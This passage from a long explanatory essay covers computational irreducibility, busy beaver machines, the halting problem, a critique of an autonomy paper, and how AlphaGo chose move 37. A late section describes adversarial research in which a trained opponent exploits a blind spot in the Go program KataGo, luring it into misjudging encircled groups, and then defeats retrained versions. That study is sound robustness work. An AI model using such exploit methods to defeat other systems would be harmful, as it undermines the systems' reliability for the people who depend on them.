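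No one has proved that Rule 30 is irreducible. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) notes that any method faster than *n*² would already be of interest, but it doesn't establish a minimum amount of work. Mathematicians have made more progress on whether the pattern's columns eventually repeat. Erica Jen showed in 1986 that no two columns can both become periodic, though one might. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) rules out the simplest remaining case, in which the centre column eventually stays one colour.

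Irreducibility in the details doesn't always prevent a rougher prediction. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) describes research in which groups of cells, treated as single larger cells, sometimes followed a predictable rule even though the automaton was irreducible. The method revealed little about Rule 30. But an observer can still reasonably predict that about half of the next million cells will be black, just as the trading program's designer can predict a year's tie-breaks in aggregate.

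When a prediction takes a lot of computation, an observer can still make it in time by starting early or using a faster computer. Someone who ran Rule 30 for a million steps last week can predict exactly what another computer will display when it runs the same program today.

### A five-line table that runs for 47 million steps

The busy beaver problem, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, concerns small Turing machines that start on a tape containing only 0s. Some of these machines stop and others run forever. Among the machines with a given number of states that do stop, the problem is to find the one that takes the most steps. With one to four states, the records are 1, 6, 21 and 107 steps. With five states the record is 47,176,870, and this machine holds it:

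| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to C |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move right, go to B |
| C | write 1, move right, go to D | write 0, move left, go to E |
| D | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move left, go to D |
| E | stop | write 0, move left, go to A |

The table shows that the machine stops only if it reads a 0 in state E. It enters E only from C, after reading a 1 and moving left. So the machine stops the first time it reads a 1 in state C with a 0 immediately to the left. The table doesn't show when that will happen, because it depends on symbols the machine wrote at earlier steps. The machine is first in state E on the seventh step, when it reads a 1 and continues.

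Running the machine for a while reveals a pattern. After 15 steps the tape contains six 1s in a row, and the machine is in state A on the 0 just to their left. It keeps returning to this arrangement with a longer row, and the remainder when the number of 1s is divided by 3 determines what comes next:

| 1s in the row | What follows | Steps taken |
|---|---|---|
| 3*k* | a row of 5*k* + 6 | 5*k*² + 19*k* + 15 |
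| 3*k* + 1 | a row of 5*k* + 9 | 5*k*² + 25*k* + 27 |
| 3*k* + 2 | the machine stops | 6*k* + 12 |

From a blank tape, which counts as a row of length 0, the lengths are

0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1,584, 2,646, 4,416, 7,366, 12,284

Dividing 12,284 by 3 leaves 2, so the machine stops. The fourteen earlier rounds take 47,152,294 steps and the last takes 24,576, for a total of 47,176,870. The machine runs this long because fourteen numbers in a row happen to leave a remainder of 0 or 1. If the remainders were random, that would happen about once in 290 tries.

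This machine isn't computationally irreducible, because a person with a pocket calculator can reproduce 47 million steps in fifteen lines. But the shortcut relies on facts about rows of 1s and division by 3, neither of which appears in the table. Someone has to discover the pattern and prove that the instructions always follow it.

Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the machine in 1989, and running it showed when it stops. Proving that no other five-state machine runs longer before stopping was harder. In 1990 Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted that nobody would ever prove it. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof, which grew out of an online collaboration that began in 2022. Most of the contributors had no academic post. One of them, known only as mxdys, completed the proof in spring 2024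 using Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof.

Each of the ten entries in a five-state table can hold any of 20 instructions or be undefined, so there are 21¹⁰, or about 16.7 trillion, possible tables. To reduce this number, the proof starts with an empty table and fills in an entry only when the machine reaches it. For example, if the first instruction makes the machine move right and remain in state A, it moves right over 0s forever. The other nine entries are never used, so one short argument covers all 794 billion tables that start with that instruction. The proof also skips copies that differ only in the names of their states or in swapping left and right. This leaves 181,385,789 machines.

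About 97 per cent of these machines soon stop or fall into a loop that a program can detect. For most of the rest, the proof identifies a feature that the starting tape has, that every instruction preserves, and that no stopping position has. A machine with such a feature can never stop, even if nobody can describe exactly what it does. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them settles into a loop only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps, so no one could have learned this by watching it run.

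The result lets us predict whether any five-state machine will stop when started on a blank tape, because one that is still running after 47,176,870 steps never will. Nobody knows the corresponding number for six states, and BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* explains that finding it requires solving at least one hard problem in number theory.

That problem comes from a six-state machine called Antihydra. Its behaviour reduces to a simple rule, which starts with 8, multiplies an even number by 3/2, and replaces an odd number *x* with (3*x* − 1)/2. The sequence begins

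8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, 303

The machine stops only if, at some point, more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones have appeared. Blanchard and colleagues report an estimate that the chance of this is less than one in 10^224,000,000, but nobody has proved that it can't happen. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) describes a system based on Google's Gemini model that finds rules of this type for other six-state machines and proves them correct. Such a rule can skip vast numbers of steps without settling whether the machine ever stops.

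### The halting problem

The difficulty with six-state machines might be temporary, but no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. A short argument proves this modern version of a result in Turing's 1936 paper.

Suppose somebody has written a checker, *H*. It takes the text of any program and any input for that program, always finishes, and always answers correctly whether the program would eventually stop on that input. A program's text is just data, so it can also serve as a program's input. Using *H*, a programmer could write another program, *D*, which takes the text of a program *p* and does the following:

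1. Run *H* to find out whether *p* would stop if its input were its own text.
2. If the answer is "it would stop", repeat an empty loop forever.
3. If the answer is "it would run forever", stop.

When *D* runs on its own text, step 1 uses *H* to determine whether *D* stops on that input. If *H* outputs that *D* stops, *D* enters the endless loop. If *H* outputs that *D* runs forever, *D* stops. Either way *H* is wrong, but it was supposed to be always right. *D* would be easy to write if *H* existed, so *H* cannot exist.

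Whether a program stops is therefore undecidable, meaning that no single procedure answers the question correctly for every program. This is true even with the complete code and input, which *H* has, and any finite amount of time to answer.

No program can therefore compute the busy beaver record for every number of states. Such a program would give a number of steps after which any machine still running would never stop, and that would solve the halting problem for machines that start on a blank tape. A version of the argument above shows that this is impossible too, because a machine can begin by writing any input it needs.

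The same difficulty applies to other questions about a program's behaviour. Suppose an inspector wants a checker that can determine, for any sprinkler program, whether it will ever open the valve. An engineer can take any program *P* that has nothing to do with sprinklers and write a sprinkler program that runs *P* and then opens the valve. That program opens the valve if and only if *P* stops, so the inspector's checker would solve the halting problem.

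Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, concerns properties that depend only on the output a program gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

The proof resembles the sprinkler example. Suppose a program that never outputs anything lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same argument works with the opposite property.) Let *Q* be a program that has the property. For any program *P*, write a new program that runs *P*, ignores its output, and then runs *Q* on the input. If *P* stops, the new program gives the same outputs as *Q*, so it has the property. If *P* runs forever, the new program never outputs anything, so it lacks the property. Anyone who could decide whether a program has the property could therefore decide whether *P* stops.

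Rice's theorem doesn't apply to facts about a program's text, such as its length, or to whether the program stops within a million steps, which anyone can find out by running it. A timed version of the halting argument limits how quickly anyone can answer that second kind of question. Suppose a predictor could determine what any program would output within a given number of steps, using far fewer steps itself. A programmer could then write a program that runs the predictor on its own text and outputs something else before the steps run out. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved a theorem of this type in 1965. It rules out a shortcut that works for every program, though many programs, such as Rule 90, have shortcuts.

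### What remains predictable

The halting theorem rules out a procedure that can tell, for every program, whether it stops, but many programs are still easy to predict. The program that prints the first hundred primes stops, and its programmer can prove it. A checker can also be useful even if it sometimes returns "don't know". The checkers in the busy beaver proof do this, and together they left only a handful of five-state machines for people to analyze individually.

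Undecidability isn't a property of a single program with a single input. Antihydra either stops or doesn't, so one of two trivial procedures, "always answer yes" and "always answer no", gives the right answer about it. Nobody can yet prove which, but that may change. Blanchard and colleagues mention a machine with 744 states that stops only if the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is false. In November 2026 a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the hypothesis, made with the help of its Claude model. According to UA.News' *Two organizations say they verified proof of Riemann hypothesis using Claude AI*, which relays a Guardian report, both organizations say they are fully confident in the proof. If the proof is correct, the 744-state machine never stops.

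Some individual questions may be harder than that. Another machine, with 748 states, searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory and stops if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, it will run forever, but a theorem of Kurt Gödel implies that proving it runs forever would require stronger assumptions than those axioms.

The halting theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no physical computer has. A deterministic machine with *b* bits of memory and no input has at most 2ᵇ states, so if it hasn't stopped after 2ᵇ steps, it must be repeating itself, as a pseudo-random generator eventually does. An observer can therefore always decide whether it stops. The proof of the halting theorem doesn't carry over because it requires *H* to fit inside *D*, and an observer's program that simulated the machine and counted to 2ᵇ would need more than *b* bits, too many to fit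 inside one of the machines it checks.

Because a real computer has finite memory, questions about what it will eventually do are decidable in principle, but answering them often takes too much computation. A machine with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. Even a much smaller machine can run for a long time before it repeats. Rule 30 on a ring of *n* cells must repeat within 2ⁿ steps, and Wolfram found that the actual period grows roughly as 2 to the power 0.63*n*. By that estimate, a ring of 40 cells repeats after some 40 million steps.

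If a program is certain to stop, anyone can find its output by running it with the same input. A language model limited to 1,000 tokens will finish, so someone with its parameters, the input text, the random seed and a server that repeats the arithmetic exactly can get its answer in advance. The same is true of a board-game program such as AlphaGo, which must choose a move before its time runs out, so undecidability doesn't explain why its makers failed to foresee a particular move.

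### Does autonomy imply undecidability?

Azadi (2025) claims in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* that unpredictability is part of what makes a system autonomous. The paper's central theorem is that, for any autonomous system, some question about its future behaviour is undecidable. If that were true, engineers could never fully work out the behaviour of an autonomous machine.

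Azadi sets three conditions for autonomy. The system must have internal states that its immediate input doesn't completely determine. It must be able to generate actions that outside stimuli don't fully determine in advance. And it must both read from and write to its environment. The thermostat in the first section seems to qualify. At 20 °C its action depends on whether the heater was already on, and it both measures and changes the room's temperature.

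The theorem depends on an earlier one, that an autonomous system capable of achieving arbitrary goals must be Turing-complete, meaning it can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. To prove this, Azadi starts with a universal Turing machine, which can simulate any other Turing machine. He matches each of its states with a state of the agent, defines the agent's decision rule to copy the machine's instructions, and uses the environment as the tape. Deciding whether the agent ever reaches a certain state is then the halting problem.

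None of these steps follows from the definition. The thermostat has two internal states, too few to simulate a universal machine on a tape of 0s and 1s. It also already has a decision rule, and replacing that rule would make it a different device. A room can't serve as the tape, because it doesn't store a long row of symbols where the thermostat left them. The argument establishes that some systems that meet the three conditions can simulate a universal machine in a suitable environment. It doesn't establish that every autonomous system can, let alone that every one does.

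A system that could achieve any goal, including completing any given computation, would have to be Turing-complete. But this follows from the condition about arbitrary goals alone, so the three conditions add nothing to the argument. The central theorem also omits the condition about goals, so as worded it applies to the thermostat.

Even for a system that runs a universal machine, the future is undecidable only as a question about all its possible starting states. For any one starting state, the question has a single answer and is therefore decidable. Azadi overlooks this in a further theorem, claiming that the question is undecidable for some individual starting states. By the usual definition of decidability, which Azadi also gives, no such states exist.

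That theorem is supposed to show that undecidability leads to computational irreducibility. According to its proof, if a shortcut existed, it would help to decide the undecidable question. But computing later states faster still doesn't show that something will never happen. For example, Antihydra has a very good shortcut, but whether it halts is still unknown.

The paper's formal definition of irreducibility has a separate fault. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. For an irreducible process *P* with input *i*, Azadi requires that for almost all inputs

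complexity of the output, given *i* ≥ running time of *P* on *i* − constant

But *P* is itself a program that produces this output when given *i*. So for every input,

complexity of the output, given *i* ≤ length of *P* + another constant

The two conditions together put a fixed limit on the running time. Suppose a program for Rule 30 is 1,000 bits long and the two constants add up to another 1,000. To satisfy the definition, the program would have to finish within 2,000 steps for almost every row, but computing the millionth cell takes about a trillion updates. The definition therefore excludes Rule 30, the standard example of a process that seems irreducible, but admits processes that nobody would call irreducible, such as a program that stops after one step.

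The same confusion affects Azadi's claim that an irreducible deterministic system generates new information at a steady rate. As with a pseudo-random generator, the rule, the starting state and the number of steps specify the entire history, however long.

A sound definition has to include the time a prediction takes, as *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* tries to do. Among the paper's limitations, Azadi mentions one candidate, Charles Bennett's "logical depth", which is roughly the time the shortest programs for an output need to produce it. An output can have a very short description and still be logically deep, as people suspect is true of Rule 30.

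Azadi also acknowledges that the framework often assumes unlimited resources. According to one of the paper's lemmas, an outside procedure can decide the behaviour of machines with finitely many configurations, which include every robot and computer unless its surroundings provide unlimited storage. Azadi denies that artificial systems can have genuine autonomy in any case, but relies on another writer's argument for this, and the three conditions do not themselves exclude a program.

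Operational autonomy and undecidability can each exist without the other. The original sprinkler has operational autonomy, yet its programmer can list its response to every possible reading. A universal machine does nothing by itself if a person has to choose each program and press a key before every step, but no procedure can determine for every program whether the machine would ever finish.

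## How AlphaGo came to play move 37

Google-owned DeepMind built AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. They capture stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016, AlphaGo played a move that hardly any professional would have considered.

Go has no dice or hidden cards, so a program could in principle find the best move by following every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that describes AlphaGo, gives figures of about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game. That makes 250¹⁵⁰ sequences, or about 10³⁶⁰. AlphaGo can examine only a tiny fraction of them, so it was trained to pick promising moves and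 to judge positions long before the game is over.

### What the programmers wrote

DeepMind's programmers wrote the rules of Go, the layout of several neural networks, the procedures that trained them, and a procedure for searching through moves. They wrote very little about where to play and included no library of openings. The networks' input included a few hand-chosen facts, such as how many empty points adjoined a group of stones and whether a certain kind of chase across the board would succeed.

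A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. AlphaGo's main network takes in 48 grids of 19 by 19 numbers, and each grid records one fact about every point on the board. Each of the network's first 12 layers uses its weights to combine the numbers around every point into new ones, then replaces negative results with zero. The 13th and last layer gives each point a score, and the same formula that turns a language model's scores into token probabilities turns these scores into move probabilities.

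From the dimensions in the paper, the version that played in matches has about 3.9 million weights.

### Learning to predict human moves

The first network, the policy network, learned to predict the moves of strong human players. Its data came from 160,000 games on an online Go server, which contained 29.4 million positions, each paired with the move the player chose. Silver and colleagues kept a million positions for testing and trained the network on the rest.

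Training repeats one small correction. Suppose a position has only three legal moves, and the network gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0, which means probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The human player chose the move with score 1. To make that move more likely, the program raises its score in proportion to 1 − 0.245 and lowers the others in proportion to their own probabilities. With a step size of 0.1, the changes are

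2 − 0.1 × 0.665 = 1.934

1 + 0.1 × 0.755 = 1.076

0 − 0.1 × 0.090 = −0.009

The probability of the human player's move has now risen from 0.245 to 0.271. The real program cannot change a score directly, because the network computes its scores from the weights. Instead, the program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the probability of the human move, then adjusts all the weights slightly to raise that probability. The network uses the same weights in every position, so the adjustment also changes its scores in positions it has never received.

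After 340 million such steps, which took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors, the network's top choice matched the human move in 57.0 per cent of the test positions. The best earlier result was 44.4 per cent. The 57.0 per cent result came from a larger and slower version of the network than the one AlphaGo used in matches, which got 55.4 per cent.

### Learning from self-play

*AlphaGo*, Google's announcement of the program, says that the goal was to beat the best players, not just mimic them. The programmers therefore copied the policy network, which had learned to predict human moves, and trained the copy in games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. A win counted as +1 and a loss as −1. After a win, the program adjusted the weights to make every move the network had played more likely, and after a loss it made them all less likely.

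This is a crude way to learn, because a player can make good moves and still lose. But moves that help to win appear more often in won games than in lost ones, so over many games the corrections make those moves more likely. The copy trained on 1.28 million games in a day, and then won more than 80 per cent of its games against the network that only imitated people.

DeepMind used the improved copy to train a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. When DeepMind first tried training it on human games, the network memorised them, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones.

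To fix this, DeepMind had the program play more than 30 million new games and kept one position from each. In every game, the policy network that imitated people played both sides up to a randomly chosen point. The program then made one random legal move, and the stronger network played both sides to the end. The value network learned from the position just after the random move and the game's result. Its error was now 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

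The random move matters for what happened in Seoul because it led the value network to train on millions of positions that followed a move no sensible player would have chosen. The network learned how often such positions were still won.

### Searching for a move

During a game, AlphaGo builds a tree of possible continuations by running many simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position at the edge. AlphaGo evaluates that position and uses the result to update the average value of each move that led there.

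To choose which move to follow, it computes a score for every legal move:

score = average value so far + bonus

bonus = 5 × prior × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move)

The prior is the probability that the policy network assigns to the move, and the visits are the number of simulations that have followed it. The average value runs from −1, a certain loss, to +1, a certain win, so 0 is an even game and +0.2 is a 60 per cent chance of winning. The square root is the same for every move in a position, so bonuses differ only in the prior divided by one plus the visits. A move's bonus therefore shrinks as the search returns to it more often.

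AlphaGo evaluates the position at the edge of the tree in two ways and takes the average. The value network gives an estimate. A simpler, faster policy also plays the game out to the end from there, choosing moves for both sides at random according to its probabilities. This is called a rollout, and its result counts as +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The fast policy matched human moves only 24.2 per cent of the time, but it takes 2 millionths of a second to choose a move, while the policy network takes 3 thousandths. The combination won at least 95 per cent of its games against versions that used only the value network or only rollouts.

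The search can settle on a move that people almost never play. Suppose, for example, that it is choosing between move A, with a prior of 0.5, and move B, with a prior of 0.0001. The search counts an untried move as even and also evaluates A as even every time, so at first the two moves differ only in their bonuses.

| Visits to A | Visits to B | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.0050 |
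| 1,000 | 0 | 0.0790 | 0.0158 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.0353 | 0.0354 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.0354 | 0.2177 |
| 5,000 | 5,001 | 0.0500 | 0.2000 |

For the first 5,000 simulations, the search follows only A. Then A's bonus falls just below B's, and B gets its first visit. Suppose B evaluates at +0.2 on that visit and every later one. Its score is now far above A's, so the search would follow only B until the total reached about 160,000 simulations, when A would get another visit.

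When the time for a move runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, because this choice is less sensitive to a few outliers than choosing the move with the highest average. In the example, AlphaGo plays B if it has more than 5,000 visits by then. If time ran out earlier, A would have the most visits but B would have the higher average. The match version of AlphaGo extends its search when the most-visited move doesn't have the highest average, which gives B time to gain more visits.

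How soon the search tries B depends heavily on A's value. If A were worth +0.1 instead of 0, the search would not try B until it had run about 49,500 simulations. AlphaGo could examine roughly 60,000 positions a second, so even this delay would be short.

The prior came from the network trained to imitate human players, although the network trained by self-play was stronger. Silver and colleagues found that the imitating network worked better in the search, presumably because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while the self-play network concentrates on a single best one. AlphaGo therefore first searches the moves a strong human would consider, but the estimates that decide which move it plays come largely from self-play.

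### Game two

AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, in Seoul. The encyclopedia article *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* dates the five games to 9–15 March 2016. By then DeepMind had made the networks larger, moved them to faster chips and retrained the value network on games that AlphaGo had played using search. The numbers in the *Nature* paper are for the October 2015 version, so they can be used to explain the method but not to reproduce the Seoul games exactly.

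AlphaGo played black in game two. On move 37, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the right-hand edge, diagonally next to a white stone on the fourth. Players often press down on a third-line stone this way. Pressing from the fifth line lets the opponent build territory along the fourth, which most professionals considered too generous.

Michael Redmond, a professional Go player commentating in English, looked back and forth between his board and the monitor to make sure he had copied the move correctly. His co-commentator thought the move was a mistake. Lee spent about 15 minutes on his reply. AlphaGo won when Lee resigned.

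After the match, Google reported that, according to its data, move 37 had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human". *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) puts the probability close to one in ten million, but the *Wired* article it cites gives one in ten thousand, so the paper's figure seems to be a slip.

The figure is an estimate of how likely a person would be to play the move, not how likely AlphaGo was to play it. With 36 stones on the board, about 325 points were empty, so someone picking one at random would have chosen this point about 30 times as often as the network expected of a strong human. Like B in the example, the move had a very low prior, and its evaluations must have been high enough to overcome this.

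AlphaGo's win doesn't prove that move 37 was good. In an essay on machine creativity, the writer John Menick suggests that AlphaGo might have played a poor move and then recovered, so that the move looked better in hindsight. He recalls the first game of the 1997 chess match between Garry Kasparov and IBM's computer Deep Blue, in which Deep Blue moved a rook for no apparent reason. Kasparov worried that the computer had understood something he had not, but a bug had made it choose a move at random.

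Menick also wonders whether move 37 was deliberately random, or whether AlphaGo had learned psychological warfare. The published design makes both very unlikely. AlphaGo plays the move it visited most often during its search, rather than drawing one at random, and its networks receive the stones on the board but no information about the opponent's state of mind.

His suggestion that move 37 was a poor move redeemed by later play is harder to dismiss, because the evaluations that favoured the move were AlphaGo's own. Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, instead calls the move decisive in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), because about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. But other moves may have been just as good, and AlphaGo shaped the following hundred moves around the stone. A better test would be to have a stronger program compare the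 position after move 37 with the positions after other moves.

### Was the move inevitable?

In the blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, the programmer Kat Bailey (2017) distinguished between whether a second AlphaGo, trained in the same way from the start, would have played the move and whether the AlphaGo that played Lee would always have played it in that position.

Bailey's answer about the second AlphaGo is clearly no. During training, the program draws human positions in random order, picks random earlier versions of itself as opponents, and samples the moves in self-play, so different draws would have produced different weights. She adds that self-play might never have explored moves of this kind, in which case the value network would not have learned how good they were.

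This shows that another AlphaGo could have played elsewhere, but not that it probably would have. Each of the value network's training games included a single random move, which exposed the network to odd moves of every kind. That weakens Bailey's last point, at least for the published version of AlphaGo. And if move 37 was the best move available, two programs that both trained to win would have some tendency to agree on it.

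For the AlphaGo that played, only chance during the game matters. Inside the search tree, it always follows the move with the highest score, according to Silver and colleagues, contrary to Bailey's claim that it samples moves from the policy network as it searches. Chance enters in the rollouts, where the fast policy draws every move at random. It also enters because AlphaGo rotates or reflects the board at random before each use of a network, and because dozens of parts of the search run at once and may finish in a different order.

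The earlier example can show how much a single rollout might matter. Suppose the value network gives B +0.4, and rollouts from B win half the time. B's long-run average is then +0.2, as before, but its first evaluation is

(0.4 + 1) / 2 = 0.7 or (0.4 − 1) / 2 = −0.3

depending on one random playout. After a 0.7, the search turns to B at once. After a −0.3, B's score is so low that it doesn't get a second visit until the total reaches about 1.46 million simulations. At 60,000 a second, this takes 24 seconds. If the search stopped before then, AlphaGo would play A, with the same weights and the same stones on the board.

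Bailey, who had only the published description to work from, concludes that AlphaGo could easily have chosen a different move. The example supports the claim that it could have, but how easily depends on the real priors, values and thinking time. AlphaGo would still choose a move after many unlucky rollouts if the move's advantage were large, or if the search had begun to explore it on earlier turns, because AlphaGo keeps the relevant part of its tree from one turn to the next. DeepMind could measure the probability of a different move by restoring the program to its state before move 37 and running the search a thousand times, much as Horace He and colleagues did with their prompt about Richard Feynman.

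### What the programmers could foresee

Before the game, DeepMind's programmers could not have predicted move 37 because they didn't know what Lee would play. Once he had placed the thirty-sixth stone, they had the code, the weights and the complete position, but they still lacked the result of a very large calculation.

For one position, the policy network multiplies each of its 3.9 million weights by a number at each of the board's 361 points, or about 1.4 billion multiplications. A person doing one a second without stopping would need 44 years. Before every move, AlphaGo runs the policy network, the value network and the rollouts for a great many positions. The distributed version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors.

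The programmers could not predict move 37 mainly because of the computation required, though randomness also contributed a little. A second AlphaGo on similar hardware could have given them a good forecast in about the time the first one took to move. A strong enough Go player could also have predicted the move, but nobody watching was strong enough to find it.

AlphaGo's code guaranteed in advance that the move would be legal and would be the one with the most visits. AlphaGo resigns when its best estimate of its chance of winning falls below 10 per cent, so any move it played would have an estimate of at least 10 per cent.

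The prediction that the move would probably win was statistical. AlphaGo had won 494 of 495 games against other programs and all five formal games against Fan Hui. These results were good evidence of how it would do against similar opponents, but Lee was much stronger. Google wrote afterwards that the 4–1 result surprised everyone, including its own team.

After a move, the programmers can inspect the prior, visit count and average value of every candidate, and the most likely continuation according to the search. Silver and colleagues published these for one position from an informal game against Fan Hui. He replied with a different move from the one AlphaGo had predicted, but said in his commentary after the game that he preferred the predicted move. For move 37, such records can show that a high value outweighed a low prior, but not why the value was high in terms that a player could apply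 to another game, because the value network outputs only a number.

Move 37 came from probability calculations. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that, until he saw the move, he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine based on such calculations.

### Move 78

AlphaGo won the first three games. On move 78 of the fourth, Lee wedged a white stone between two black ones. Google estimates the chance of a human playing this move at 1 in 10,000, the same as for move 37.

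AlphaGo answered badly. Hassabis reported on Twitter at the time that the mistake was move 79, when the value network still estimated AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70 per cent. The estimate didn't collapse until around move 87. AlphaGo then made a series of obviously bad moves and eventually resigned.

The search rule may partly explain why AlphaGo was unprepared for Lee's move 78. The same rule selects the opponent's replies during the search, and a reply with a prior of 0.0001 gets its first visit only after thousands of visits to other replies. Every simulation passes through the current position, so the search soon reaches even an unlikely move there. But a position several moves ahead may get only a few hundred visits in total, too few for the search to try an unlikely reply. The low human prior therefore delayed move 37 only briefly on AlphaGo's own turn, while a similarly low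 prior could have kept the search from considering move 78 at all when it was still several moves away.

This can't be the whole explanation. Once Lee had placed the stone, AlphaGo could devote its entire search to its reply. It still estimated its chance of winning at 70 per cent, so its evaluations of the resulting positions must have been wrong as well.

David Silver, who led the project, cancelled the next day's sightseeing so that the team could look for a fault in the program. IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) reports that they found no bug, and that team member Ioannis Antonoglou joked that the bug was Lee's move. A bug is usually code that doesn't do what its programmer intended, but AlphaGo's code apparently did everything the team intended. The error was in what the networks had learned, or failed to learn, rather than in any line of code.

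### Learning from moves that nobody can explain

Professional players began to copy AlphaGo before they understood it. Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) describes them trying its unusual openings in tournaments, including an early invasion of the corner that experts would have thought unwise two years earlier. Their results did not clearly improve, perhaps because they didn't know how to follow up the moves. Lee's *8 years later* (2024) says that players around the world have since used AlphaGo to look for new moves and ideas.

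In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether people can learn such ideas more systematically. They studied AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi entirely from self-play. For chess, they looked for patterns in the network's internal numbers that separated the sequences of moves AlphaZero preferred from those it rejected. They treated each pattern as a possible concept.

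Many such concepts would be useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them. They kept a concept only if training another network on example positions made it better at choosing AlphaZero's moves in new examples. They also discarded concepts they could reconstruct too easily from human games.

Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than at the start. The study had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions, so part of the improvement may have come from getting used to the task. The players received moves and continuations without explanations, and had to work out the underlying ideas for themselves. Still, the result suggests that people can come to understand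 some of a program's unfamiliar moves.

Even a program this strong may not be reliable in every position. KataGo, a free Go program that uses methods similar to AlphaZero's, normally beats the best humans. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent solely to defeat it. The opponent played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned from the results which positions led KataGo to blunder. It won more than 97 per cent of its games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level.

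Ordinary amateurs could beat the opponent. Its main strategy was to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group, and then to surround the ring. KataGo kept evaluating the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the study, learned the strategy and used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

This weakness resembles AlphaGo's failure after move 78. In both cases, a search guided by learned estimates went wrong where the estimates were wrong. But the ring strategy works repeatedly, whereas Lee found his move once, under pressure, in a particular position. KataGo's excellent record against normal opponents had not revealed the weakness, because normal opponents don't try to build such rings.

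KataGo's developers added examples of the trick to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others. One repeated the cycle of attack and retraining several times, and the other replaced the network with one of a different design. For each defence, the researchers trained a new opponent that beat the improved program in most games.

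## How far the design limits what a machine can do

Johnson and Verdicchio argue that every machine's design limits how unpredictable it can be. Move 37 surprised AlphaGo's makers, for example, but all AlphaGo did was choose a point on a Go board. Designers choose a machine's sensors, which determine what can influence it. They also choose its actuators and write the operations that control them, which determine what it can do. Even a machine that takes its random numbers from a beam splitter can use them only to select among actions that its parts allow.

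### What a Roomba will never do

A Roomba's owner can't predict its path across the floor but can be sure that it won't fly or climb the walls, because it visibly lacks the parts. Johnson and Verdicchio apply the same reasoning to software. Someone who read the Roomba's program and found no operation for computing the square root of 2 could predict that the Roomba would never do so. In their view, learning doesn't remove such limits. They imagine a future Roomba that has a camera and learns from its owner's complaints not to suck up Lego. The owner might not foresee which objects it will avoid, but it would still only be steering around things on the floor.

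We can safely predict that a Roomba won't fly, even though it can do an enormous number of things. If it chooses among ten commands ten times a second, it could produce any of 10³⁶⁰⁰⁰ sequences in an hour. Nobody has to examine them, because every command leaves the robot on the floor, so every sequence does too. The busy beaver proof used the same kind of reasoning to show that many machines never stop.

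A robot's design limits its movements but not all their consequences. A robot that never leaves the floor can still push a door shut or knock over a lamp.

The prediction about the square root needs more care, because a program can compute √2 with nothing but addition and division. It starts with *x* = 1 and repeatedly replaces *x* with the average of *x* and 2/*x*:

1, 1.5, 1.41667, 1.414216

After three steps the answer is correct to five decimal places, though no instruction mentions a square root. A careful reader of a Roomba's fixed program could notice these steps, so Johnson and Verdicchio's prediction holds if the reader considers what the instructions do together. The prediction fails for a program that can write and run other programs, because such a program could put the steps together itself, and a reader would find no sign of them in its original code.

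### From tweets to commands

Johnson and Verdicchio apply their argument to Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that learned racial slurs from Twitter users. They call it an extreme case of unpredictable results, but note that only the content of its tweets was unforeseen, and that it did not learn to do something else, such as use internet banking. They add that its designers might have prevented the slurs by testing for them or by watching Tay more closely when it first went online.

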